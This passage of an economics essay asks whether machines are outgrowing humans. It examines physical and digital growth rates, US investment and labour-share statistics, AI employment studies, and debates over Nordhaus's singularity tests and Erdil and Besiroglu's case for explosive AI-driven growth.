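The table summarizes the series. Annual growth refers to the machine quantity, and the growth gap is in percentage points, using continuous rates as in the formula for shares. Human bodies and brains are assumed to grow at the same rate as the population, and total DNA is assumed to stay constant.

| Machine quantity | Compared with | Growth a year | Growth gap | Machine share of the two combined |
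|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made mass | Living mass | 3.5% | 3.5 | 50% (2020) |
| Human-made mass | Human bodies | 3.5% | 2.6 | Over 99.9% |
| Stored digital data | DNA in all cells | 30–38% | 26–32 | Under a trillionth of 1% (2014) |
| Stored digital data | Storage in human brains | 30–38% | 25–31 | 41% (2014) |
| Industrial robots | People | 9% | 8 | 0.06% (2024) |
| AI computing | Human brains | 230% | 118 | 0.0002–0.2% (2025) |
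| Data-centre electricity | All other electricity use | 12% | 9 | 1.5% (2024) |

Every gap is positive, which is good evidence for Tyler's claim that machine quantities grow faster than human ones. The share ranges from almost nothing to almost everything and has little to do with the size of the gap. AI computing has by far the largest gap but one of the smallest shares. Human-made mass has the smallest gap, yet its share is the largest when measured against human bodies, because people had been building in stone and brick for thousands of years before computer chips existed.

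If we nevertheless apply the formula to AI computing, machines would be doing half of all thinking by some date between 2031 and early 2037. The thousandfold uncertainty about the brain's computing power moves the date by only about six years, so the result looks much more precise than it is. The date depends almost entirely on the growth rate, which comes from only a few years of exceptional investment. To match 8.2 billion brains by 2031, installed computing would have to grow about 550-fold. With chips as efficient as the H100, that would take more electricity than the world now generates. Chips will improve, but the calculation assumes that they, their factories and their power supply will all keep pace with this growth.

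By the same calculation, industrial robots would equal people in number in about 2121. The growth rate is misleading here for a simpler reason, which is that it would fall if factories kept installing the same number of robots each year. They installed 542,000 in 2024, almost exactly as many as in 2023, and the stock grew because new robots outnumbered the ones that wore out. The federation assumes that a robot lasts 12 years, so if installations stayed at that level, the stock would stop growing at about 6.5 million. Robots would then never make up a tenth of 1% of robots and people combined.

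Human-made mass has the longest record, and Galbraith and colleagues find that growth of 3.6% a year fits the period since 1900 well. But extrapolating that rate back from today's trillion tonnes puts the total at one tonne in the thirteenth century. The Great Pyramid of Giza, finished more than 3,000 years before that, weighs about 6 million tonnes. Galbraith and colleagues calculate that human-made mass grew by less than 0.1% a year on average between the building of the pyramid and 1900. Someone who measured it for a century during most of that time would also have found steady growth, but a forecast based on that growth would have been far too low for the twentieth century.

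## Economic measures of the machine share

Comparing a brain with a chip, or a muscle with a motor, requires a conversion rule that nobody can check. Spending on people and machines can be compared in money, because bread and servers both have prices. Korinek used official US statistics to estimate how much of the economy's spending goes to each. Other statistics divide up income, working time and jobs.

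### Korinek's table for 2018

In slides for a February 2019 talk, Korinek sorted US spending in the second quarter of 2018 by whether humans or machines absorb it. He assigned household consumption to humans, private investment to machines and government spending to both. On the income side, he assigned all national income to humans and all depreciation to machines. Depreciation is the value that buildings, equipment and other assets lose each year through wear and age.

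The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) contains the figures needed to rebuild his table:

| Korinek's category | Official category | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human absorption | Household consumption | $13.9 trillion (68%) | $21.0 trillion (68%) |
| Machine absorption | Private investment | $3.6 trillion (18%) | $5.5 trillion (18%) |
| Shared absorption | Government spending | $3.5 trillion (17%) | $5.3 trillion (17%) |
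| Machine income | Depreciation | $3.3 trillion (16%) | $5.1 trillion (16%) |

The spending percentages are shares of GDP. They add up to more than 100% because Americans buy more from abroad than they sell there. Korinek measured depreciation as a share of gross national product, which differs from GDP by less than 2%.

The machine share of spending did not change in seven years, and more recent data also show no change. Private investment made up 20.6% of investment and household consumption combined in 2018 and again in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Private Domestic Investment* and *Personal Consumption Expenditures*. Measured as investment's share of GDP, the machine share was higher in 1984, when personal computers were new, than it is now. It reached 20.3% that year, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis data.

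Most private investment only replaces what has worn out. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Net domestic investment* puts private investment after depreciation at $1.25 trillion a year in early 2026, or 22% of the gross figure. In Korinek's model, only that 22% would count as an increase in the quantity of machines.

The machine share also looks so modest because of how he treats income. National income includes profits, interest and rent as well as wages, so he assigns everything machines earn above their upkeep to their human owners. This matches the human maximum in his model, where people own everything. It reasonably describes ownership today, but it means the income side of the table could not show a takeover unless machines came to own property.

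### What investment includes

Machine absorption is a much wider category than Korinek's own idea of a machine agent. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a Darden School of Business article about his work, an intelligent agent must act autonomously, sense its surroundings, affect them and pursue goals. The examples include the algorithms that the investment firm Vanguard uses to advise customers. Machine absorption also includes buildings, which meet none of these conditions. Housing made up 22% of private investment in 2025, and offices, shops, factories and other business structures made up another 16%.

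The statistics also classify similar machines differently depending on who buys them. A car counts as investment if a taxi firm buys it and as consumption if a family does. In 2025, households spent $2.3 trillion on durable goods such as cars, washing machines and furniture, more than businesses spent on equipment. About a fifth of government spending was investment in things such as roads, schools and weapons, and most of the rest paid for services.

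The machine share of GDP in 2025 therefore depends on which purchases one includes:

| Purchases counted as machine absorption | Billions of dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Private and government investment | 6,575 | 21.4% |
| Private investment (Korinek's definition) | 5,463 | 17.7% |
| Business equipment, software and household durables | 4,663 | 15.2% |
| Private investment without housing | 4,271 | 13.9% |
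| Business equipment and software | 2,399 | 7.8% |
| Information-processing equipment and software | 1,383 | 4.5% |

Business equipment and software come closest to Tyler's idea of parts that sense, process and act. They amount to 7.8% of GDP, less than half of Korinek's figure.

Korinek thinks his figure is severely underestimated, for a different reason. Firms treat much of what machines use, such as electricity and maintenance, as a running cost. GDP counts only final products, so it includes these costs only as part of the price of what the firm sells. A bank's electricity bill for its servers, for example, becomes part of the cost of banking and is counted as human consumption.

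He does not estimate how much is missing, but electricity is probably a small part of it. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 415 terawatt-hours that the world's data centres used in 2024 would have cost about $42 billion. American businesses spent 15 times as much on information-processing equipment alone in 2025. Engineers' salaries and fees for online computing may add far more, but it is debatable whether the machine or the engineer absorbs a salary spent on food and rent.

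### Has the machine economy grown faster?

According to a Darden School of Business article, Korinek also said that the machine-driven economy had grown by double digits for two decades, while the human-driven economy had been fairly stagnant for one. That seems to contradict a constant share. A second Darden article gives the period of double-digit growth as one decade, and counts technology companies such as Google and Facebook as machine agents because they gather wealth and use it to maintain and improve themselves. Neither article explains how he measured the growth.

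The categories in his table do not support the claim. Between 2018 and 2025, consumption and private investment both grew by about 6% a year before inflation. After inflation, the Bureau of Economic Analysis figures imply that each grew by about 21% over the whole period, or 2.7% to 2.8% a year. Business equipment grew by only 15% over the period. At 10% a year, it would have almost doubled.

The claim does not fit the preceding decades either, at least when measured in dollars. If investment had grown seven percentage points a year faster than everything else for 20 years before 2018, it would have had to start at about 5% of GDP to end at 18%. Its actual share in 1988 was 17.9%.

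A possible defence is that machines and people use different goods. Korinek argues that prices fall faster for the goods machines use, because the goods people use take more labour to produce. A dollar buys much more computing than it did 20 years ago, for example, but not much more childcare. The same growth in dollars is therefore faster "from machine perspective" than from a human one.

The argument is sound in principle, but the difference in prices was small in 2025. Consumer prices rose by 2.6%, business equipment prices by 2.3%, and the prices of software, research and other intellectual property by 1.1%. The US economy grew by 5.1% in dollars, which is about 2.4% when adjusted for consumer prices and about 4%, still far from double digits, when adjusted for intellectual property prices. The price of information-processing equipment even rose faster than consumer prices between the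 last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, by 3.4% compared with 2.8%.

Investment in computing did grow at double-digit rates. Over the same four quarters, real investment in information-processing equipment grew by 28% and in software by 14%, compared with 2.2% for household consumption. For the third quarter of 2026, Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports annual growth rates of 37.4% for information-processing equipment, 9.6% for software and 3.8% for consumer spending.

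The human economy also grew. Real spending on health care, the nearest thing to human maintenance, rose by 5% in the year to the end of 2025. Health care's share of GDP rose from 11.4% to 11.7%, more than twice the share that all businesses spent on information-processing equipment and software combined. Korinek himself points out that people devote more and more resources to improving themselves through education and health care.

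### AI investment, revenue and adoption

Spending on computing grew quickly in 2025 without raising the investment share because other kinds of investment shrank relative to the economy:

| Type of private investment | Share of GDP, end of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Software | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Housing | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Business structures | 3.1% | 2.8% |
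| All private investment | 17.6% | 17.5% |

Investment in computing equipment and software together rose by almost 0.6 percentage points of GDP in a year, while investment in housing and business structures fell by about 0.5. Smaller stocks of unsold goods account for much of the rest. Total investment therefore does not show one of the largest shifts towards machines in recent years.

The shift has begun to show in broader measures too. Bureau of Economic Analysis data show that business investment excluding housing rose from 13.8% of GDP in early 2025 to 14.1% in early 2026. Over the same period, investment in business structures fell from 3.0% to 2.7% of GDP, even though it includes the buildings that house data centres.

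Spending on information-processing equipment and software grew by 20% in dollars during 2025, while household consumption grew by 5%, a gap of about 13 percentage points in continuous rates. If both kept growing at these rates, the formula for shares implies that they would be equal in about 2046. This forecast relies on a single year of an investment boom, so it mainly shows how long it would take even at an exceptional growth rate. It also assumes that investors would keep paying for the equipment whatever it earned.

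These categories are only a rough guide to AI. Information-processing equipment includes telephone networks and medical scanners, and most software has nothing to do with AI. Data-centre construction is easier to identify but leaves out the servers, which usually cost more than the building. The US Census Bureau put construction spending on data centres at about $40 billion a year in mid-2025, or 0.13% of GDP. The Darden School of Business says technology companies spent $20 billion, about 0.1% of GDP, on server farms in 2018, though it is unclear whether this includes equipment.

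Investment in computing had a larger effect on growth than on the level of GDP. Information-processing equipment and software contributed 0.63 percentage points to the US economy's 2.2% growth in 2025. This figure overstates their contribution to American production, because firms import much of the equipment and GDP subtracts imports. Early estimates can also change a lot. The government first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, then raised it to 4.3% less than a month later (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

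AI companies' revenue was still tiny compared with this investment in 2025. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took in about $13 billion worldwide that year, equal to 0.04% of US GDP. But that was about three and a half times its 2024 revenue, and at that rate it would not stay tiny for long. Revenue is also a poor measure of the work AI does, since a company may pay a few hundred dollars a year for software that saves an employee several weeks.

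In the Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The survey counts a bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot the same as a bank that has automated its call centres. The adoption rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of firms that AI has changed substantially, and it does not measure how much of their work AI does.

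### The labour share

Korinek lists a declining labour share, rising pay for programmers and rising land prices in Silicon Valley among the signs that machine agents may already be gaining ground. Trammell and Korinek, by contrast, describe a stable labour share as a long-standing feature of industrialised countries that AI might end. Whether the labour share has declined or stayed stable depends on the country, the period and several accounting choices.

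Labour's share of the output of US businesses outside farming stayed between about 60% and 66% from 1947 to 2000, then fell, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 53.8%, the lowest since the series began. Most of the fall happened before generative AI existed.

Karabarbounis and Neiman found in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) that labour's share of corporate income fell worldwide by about five percentage points between 1975 and 2012. They attributed roughly half of the fall to cheaper investment goods, especially computers, which led firms to replace workers with capital. This explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. They estimated it at about 1.25, but most other estimates are below 1.

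The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, uses a broader measure that includes the earnings of the self-employed. It estimates that labour received 53.0% of the world's income in 2014 and 52.4% in 2024. At that rate, labour's share would fall below half in about 40 years.

The self-employed are difficult to include in the labor share because their income is partly pay for their work and partly a return on what they own, such as a plumber's van. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly wage as employees and treats the rest of their income as capital income. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin conclude that this method produced about a third of the apparent fall in the US labor share.

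Housing can also lower the labour share of the whole economy without any machine replacing a worker. National accounts treat homeowners as landlords who pay rent to themselves and count this rent as capital income, so the labour share can fall when house prices and rents rise. *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie, 2015) found that housing explained nearly all of the long-run increase in capital's share of net income in large rich countries. When *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share* (Gutiérrez and Piton, 2020) removed housing and treated self-employment consistently, the labour share still fell in the US but stayed fairly stable in most other advanced economies.

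Whether to subtract depreciation matters more as equipment becomes shorter-lived. If labour receives 63% of GDP when depreciation takes 12%, and 60% when depreciation takes 16.5% (its 2025 level), labour's share of what remains is 72% in both cases. The gross share is better for measuring how much of the economy's output goes to machines, including their upkeep, while the net share is better for measuring how people divide what is left.

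Statisticians also now count software and research as investment rather than running costs, which adds to both GDP and capital income. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020) argue in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* that this change accounts for essentially the whole long-run fall in labor's share of US income. For most purposes, their finding makes the fall look like an accounting effect. The change still matters somewhat to the takeover argument, because software and research results are the designs people use to build and run machines. But programmers and scientists produce these assets, and the income from them goes to the firms' owners.

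US evidence indicates that the labour share has fallen since 2000, but machines are not clearly the cause. Weaker trade unions, imports and the growing market power of large firms could all have the same effect. The fall also didn't raise machine absorption. Labour lost several percentage points of business income while investment stayed near 18% of GDP, so most of the extra capital income must have gone to other uses, including consumption by capital owners.

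### Who does the tasks

A share of tasks measures the division of work more directly than a share of income, but it is harder to observe. The World Economic Forum's 2018 *Future of Jobs Report*, as cited by the Darden School of Business, predicted that machines would perform 42% of existing task hours by 2022, up from 29% in 2018. The Forum asked large employers to estimate both figures.

Its later reports show that the machine share of tasks rose by five percentage points in five years, when employers had expected 13 points in four. In 2020 employers put the share at 33% and expected 47% by 2025. In 2023 they put it at 34% and expected about 42% by 2027, five years later than they had first predicted it would reach that level.

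For the machine share to rise from 29% to 42% in four years, machine task hours must grow about 14 percentage points a year faster than human ones. The reported rise to 34% implies a gap of less than 5 points. If that gap persisted, machines would reach half of all task hours in about 2037. But the samples differed between surveys, and few employers can measure how their staff divide their time with machines, so a difference of one or two points may mean nothing.

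The 2025 report added a category for work that people and machines do together. Employers said that people did 47% of tasks mainly alone, technology did 22%, and the two did 30% together. Some tasks that employers previously assigned to machines presumably moved to the new category, so the 22% does not show that automation had declined since 2023. Employers expected the three categories to be nearly equal by 2030. The machine share would then be between about one third and two thirds, depending on how much of the joint work one attributes to machines.

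Software companies report much higher shares for programming. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By the following spring he put the share at over 30%. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in October 2025 that AI wrote 90% of the code there. These figures are self-reported, and both companies sell AI systems that write code, so they have a reason to choose measures that produce high figures.

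Even an accurate figure for the machine share of code would not measure the machine share of programmers' work, because programmers also decide what to build, test it and find out why it fails. The figure also depends on what counts as code. For decades, programs called compilers have translated what programmers write into the instructions that a processor carries out. Machines have therefore written almost all processor instructions since long before AI, and the number of programmers grew throughout that time.

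### Employment

If machines are displacing people, the effects should appear in employment before they appear in a country's labour share. It makes sense to look at young workers in jobs that AI can do, because firms can stop hiring beginners more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for millions of American workers. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compares changes in their employment since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It also compares occupations within the same firm, so that firms cutting all kinds of jobs don't distort the result.

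By September 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no comparable fall. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Pay changed little, so firms seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer young people rather than paying them less.

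The 16% is a difference between groups, not a count of lost jobs. If young people who would have become programmers became nurses instead, the gap would widen without anyone being unemployed. The payroll records also don't directly show whether a particular firm used AI.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Lichtinger and Hosseini used job advertisements and online career histories for about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted firms as adopters if they advertised for staff to introduce generative AI. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. Most of the difference came from slower hiring. Adopters may differ from other firms in other ways, though. Many are technology companies that hired unusually heavily in 2021 and then cut back when interest rates rose.

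Remote work may also explain this pattern. Jobs that AI can do mostly involve a computer, and so do jobs that people can do from home. Beginners learn partly from colleagues nearby, so firms with remote staff may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) found evidence of this in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, a study of software engineers at a large company. Before the pandemic, engineers who sat near their teammates received about a fifth more comments on their code than those whose teams were split between buildings. The difference largely disappeared when everyone began working from home.

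Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested this explanation by repeating their analysis for occupations that people cannot easily do from home, and young workers in the exposed ones still fell behind. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could explain part of it in occupations such as programming. The timing does little to separate the two causes, because firms were still deciding their remote-work policies when ChatGPT appeared.

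Studies of the whole workforce found much smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official pay and hours records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on either and could rule out average changes of more than one or two per cent. Workers who used AI reported saving about 3% of their working time. Savings that small would be hard to detect in employment figures even if firms had cut jobs to match.

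## Whether the growth will continue

Every forecast of a rising machine share extends a past growth rate into the future, and economists disagree about whether that is safe. They mostly dispute whether economic growth will accelerate as machines help to build better machines. The gradual argument makes a weaker assumption, that machine quantities will keep growing faster than human ones. Suppose growth in some machine quantity slows from 10% a year to 3%, while the human population goes from growing nearly 1% a year to shrinking 0.5%. Machine growth would not be explosive, but it would still exceed human growth by 3.5 percentage points. Machines that began with a 20% share would pass half in about 40 years and 90% in about 100.

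### Nordhaus's model of an economic singularity

Nordhaus uses "singularity" to mean a point in economic history after which improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy so fast that growth keeps accelerating. In his simulation, which Hanson summarises in *Failed Singularity Model*, the labour force is constant, each unit of capital does 10% more work every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. The pace of invention stays constant, but growth accelerates because the part of the economy that improves by 10% a year makes up a growing share of the total.

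In a simplified version, machines earn 20% of income at the start, and the stock of capital grows exactly as fast as output. Output then grows by 10% × s/(1 − s) a year, where s is the machine share of income. That share grows by 2% a year, which is 10% × (σ − 1)/σ.

| Years from start | Machine share of income | Growth of output a year | Growth of wages a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.5% | 2% |
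| 35 | 40% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| 46 | 50% | 10% | 8% |
| 60 | 67% | 20% | 16% |
| 66 | 75% | 30% | 24% |

After about 80 years the machine share reaches 100% and the formula gives infinite growth, so some limit missing from the model would have to constrain growth. Investment would also have to absorb a growing part of output to keep up with this growth, so the acceleration would probably come later than in the table.

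Nordhaus calls substitutability the key question because whether growth continues depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ). With the same technical progress, growth stays at 2.5% a year forever if σ = 1. If σ = 0.5, the machine share of income halves every seven years, and growth has almost stopped after 35 years.

Newer theory suggests that a singularity may not require a high elasticity. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy that accumulates both capital and data, and uses the data to automate work. Either kind of accumulation alone gives only finite growth, but together they reinforce each other until output becomes infinite within a finite time, even if additional data bring steeply diminishing returns. This result removes one theoretical obstacle to a singularity but isn't evidence that one has begun.

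### The tests and the data to 2026

Nordhaus also worked out what statisticians should observe as a singularity approached. Summaries differ on how many tests he ran. In his post, Hanson counts six predictions, four of which the data contradict, and mentions the elasticity separately. Futurism counts seven indicators, with two met, and the extra one is probably the elasticity. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists six from the version published in 2021, leaving out wages and the prices of capital goods but including productivity growth missing from official accounts.

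Stanford has updated three of the tests and added others, with results to July 2026. The table sets the seven tests beside the more recent evidence:

| Expected before a singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Evidence to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Best estimates below 1 | Most estimates between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | No break from recent levels |
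| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Rising by about 0.5 points a year | Still rising |
| Capital goods become cheaper ever faster | Only slow falls outside computing | Business equipment cost 2.3% more in 2025 |
| Capital grows faster than output | It grew more slowly | Stanford does not track this |
| Information makes up more of the capital stock | Rising, but over a century from dominance | Mixed, mostly rising |
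| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | Stanford does not track this |

Hanson writes that even the two trends that fit the theory imply that growth would take a century or more to exceed 20% a year. He notes that other economic models of a singularity are possible, and asks whether anyone can find a simple one that fits the data better.

The failed test on capital and output is weaker evidence than the other tests. Stanford Digital Economy Lab drops it because the ratio of capital to output could rise or fall. The ratio would rise if firms accumulated machines before the machines raised output much. But once machines did nearly all the work, each would produce more and the ratio would fall.

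Capital's rising share is the best evidence on the other side, but how fast it is rising depends on the measure. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) puts the fall in the US labour share since its 1960 peak at about 19%, or roughly 12 percentage points. That is about 0.2 points a year, less than half the pace in the table. At that rate, labour's share would take well over 200 years to reach zero.

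A Stanford lab grades 12 data series by how strongly they point towards explosive growth. Six are neutral, including growth in output, productivity and energy use. Four give mild evidence, including electricity generation and real interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer soon. The two that give strong evidence are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the stock of business assets. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

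Stanford fits a trend to the years before 2020, holds it flat at its 2010 level and checks whether recent values are far above that level. A series can therefore count as strong evidence just by continuing to rise at its earlier pace, which the lab says it intended. Both series with strong results have done this, so they support the claim that a gap persists much better than the claim that growth is accelerating.

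One of Stanford's neutral indicators traces a dollar spent on electronics back through the whole supply chain and measures what share ultimately goes to owners of capital instead of workers. A figure of 100% would mean that machines were making machines with no paid human help at any stage. The figure is flat or falling slightly, so the chip boom has not yet made the industry less dependent on labour.

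Ray Kurzweil thinks that official statistics miss most of the benefit of information technology because so much of it is free. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate that counting free digital content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014. According to FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay Kurzweil wrote in 2001 implied US growth of at least 3.5% a year from about 2002, but by 2024 growth had exceeded that rate only in 2004 and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic recession.

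FAI also estimates how fast growth would have to be to signal a break with the past. It fits a simple statistical model to US growth since late 2020 and finds that a quarter of 5% annualised growth would be unremarkable, but 10% would fall well outside the model's range. The sample is small, at about 20 quarters, and begins in the middle of an unusual recovery. Even so, the result suggests that a good year or two would not settle whether growth had broken with the past.

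### Did growth peak around 1960?

The writer Magnus Vinding thinks the fastest growth is already behind us. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year on average in the 1960s and by about 3% in the 2010s. Population growth fell from about 2% to 1.2% over the same period, which explains less than half of the slowdown.

In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding adds that scientific progress has slowed and that chips can't shrink much further. Many other machines are close to their physical limits. Electric motors already turn about 90% of the energy they use into motion, so they can never become ten times as efficient.

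More generally, Vinding argues that human thinking is only one bottleneck among many. New technology also needs mines, power stations, factories and instruments, and machines have done much of this work for a long time. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic for decades, and engineers use them to design better computers, yet growth has fallen. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who used the chip maker Intel as an example in 2010. Faster chips help Intel's engineers design still faster ones, but the company's growth slowed as it became larger. Vinding argues that if a million times as many programmers appeared tomorrow, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back.

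This view fits the gradual argument well. Vinding counts Tyler among the writers with an outlook like his own, and expects machines to keep taking over tasks at roughly the same pace as they have so far.

Critics who discussed the argument with Vinding said that today's machines are a poor guide to machines that can do everything people do. A skilled worker takes about 20 years to raise and train, while a factory might turn out a skilled robot in days. Explosive growth would not require much better chips either, because firms could build far more chip factories and mines. Vinding answered that machines overtake people one task at a time, so he sees no point at which growth should suddenly jump. If the robot population kept growing by 12% a year while each robot contributed fewer and fewer innovations, economic growth could not exceed 12%.

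Some of Vinding's evidence about hardware is out of date. He wrote that the rapid growth in computing for the largest AI training runs seemed to have stopped after 2018. Epoch AI's estimate that installed AI computing has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 is strong evidence to the contrary. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving of computing prices every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys only about a third more computing each year. Most of the increase must therefore have come from buying more chips, as the critics expected. But Vinding's main observation still holds, since the growth in computing has not yet raised the growth rate of the whole economy.

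The historical evidence supports both sides, depending on how far back one looks. A report for Open Philanthropy finds that income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Over the past 10,000 years, however, growth rates have risen enormously, and David Roodman's statistical model of that longer record predicts much faster growth ahead. Vinding objects that the model's fit to current growth has steadily worsened. Growth was nearly always near the top of the model's predicted range from 1600 to 1970, but has been near the bottom since 1980.

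Hanson reads the same record as a few sudden jumps between long periods of steady growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Two jumps are very little evidence for a third, but they show that a long steady period doesn't rule one out. They also limit what Nordhaus's tests can show, because statistics from an era of steady growth might give little warning of its end.

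A blog post called *1960* (2019) attributes the turning point to smaller families. The scientist Heinz von Foerster observed in 1960 that world population had been growing at an ever faster rate. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, which in turn fed more people. The pattern broke almost as soon as he published, because couples began to have fewer children than they could afford. On this account, extra wealth no longer led to more inventors, so the feedback loop stopped.

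If that explanation is right, growth will keep slowing unless something makes up for the shortage of inventors. The Center for Global Development expects living standards to rise more slowly because the world is producing fewer potential innovators and research is becoming less productive. Vinding doubts that AI would be enough to reverse this. Others think AI would again let wealth increase the number of researchers, because money can buy AI systems that do research even though it no longer leads to more human researchers.

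### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu make this case in detail. They define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a single year, and ask how likely it is if AI can do most or all human work. Their main argument uses a simple production function:

Y = A × K^β

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is the stock of machines, which now includes AI workers. The exponent β measures how much output rises when the economy has more machines. Research raises A, but good ideas become harder to find. According to one estimate for the US economy, doubling research effort eventually raises A by only about 25%.

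Suppose β = 1, so doubling the number of machines doubles output. If the economy also doubles its research effort, output rises about 2.5-fold. That leaves more than twice as much to reinvest, so the next doubling comes sooner. Growth keeps accelerating as long as β is above about 0.68. The same theory fits past growth, which accelerated while population depended on the food supply and stopped accelerating once population growth slowed.

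Their next argument doesn't depend on technical progress. If AI workers are cheap enough, investment alone can expand the workforce fast enough for growth to exceed 30% a year. They find that this happens when adding an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is now the fraction of output that society invests. Assuming that matching a person takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, they put the cost at about $15,000, which requires an investment rate of about 20%. Many countries already invest that much.

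This calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, the cost rises to $150,000 and society would have to invest everything it produced. The $15,000 also appears to cover only one year of a chip's work, but the relevant cost in the model is that of adding a worker to the stock. With their own figures for a chip that lasts three years, the price is about $36,000 and the required investment rate about 37%. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. But computing should become ten times cheaper in a little over eight years at the trend they cite, so the argument becomes stronger the later human-level AI arrives.

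### Tasks that resist automation

Jones and Tonetti's weak links are the most serious difficulty for such models, because human work that machines cannot do may hold back everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much partial automation could achieve. They let machines supply unlimited amounts of every automated task and move all other resources to the rest. If a fraction f of tasks remains, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), where σ is now the elasticity between tasks:

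| Tasks not automated | Rise in output at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7-fold | 4-fold | 10-fold |
| 25% | 7-fold | 16-fold | 100-fold |
| 10% | 27-fold | 100-fold | 2,200-fold |
| 5% | 72-fold | 400-fold | 22,000-fold |

The column for σ = 0.3 uses the elasticity that Jones and Tonetti assume. Even with that elasticity, automating three quarters of all tasks would make the economy seven times as large. Whether this counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. A sevenfold rise means growth of about 32% a year if it takes seven years, but only 5% if it takes 40.

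These are upper limits, since no machine is infinitely productive. If AI added only nine times the current amount of work on each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that all the computing hardware then in existence could simulate at most about 100 million workers. That many workers would add little to a human workforce of several billion unless many more chips were made.

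When tasks are poor substitutes, most of the gain in output comes at the end, as the last bottlenecks disappear. Suppose that machines take over 1% of today's tasks each year and σ is 0.5. By the same formula, output grows by 2% a year at first, 4% after 50 years, 8% after 75 and 20% after 90. Slow growth today could therefore be followed by very fast growth, if machines can eventually do the remaining tasks.

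Weak links do not rule out explosive growth. *Data-Driven Automation* notes that Jones and Tonetti themselves find a singularity in a growth model if capital benefits enough from the stock of ideas. The disagreement is largely about how hard the last tasks are to automate. Building general-purpose robots may take far more data and research than automating office work, and Erdil and Besiroglu consider this one of the more convincing objections to their case. They think full automation could come as late as 30 to 40 years after the first large economic effects of AI, but not 80. That range comes from speculative studies of how much computing AI will need.

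### Energy, land and regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that physical resources leave plenty of room for growth. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use. Towns, roads and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If built-up land had to expand in proportion to output, the economy could grow by 30% a year for about 16 years before all the habitable land was covered.

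That may be enough for explosive growth, but habitable land includes farms and forests, so machines could use all of it only by taking over the land that feeds people. Korinek's model describes this conflict. A limit on land can therefore hurt people even if it comes too late to prevent explosive growth.

Factories and power stations take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China's economy sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so explosive growth would require only doubling the best known rate. However, China was copying existing technology from elsewhere, while an economy at the technological frontier would have to invent new technology as well as build the factories.

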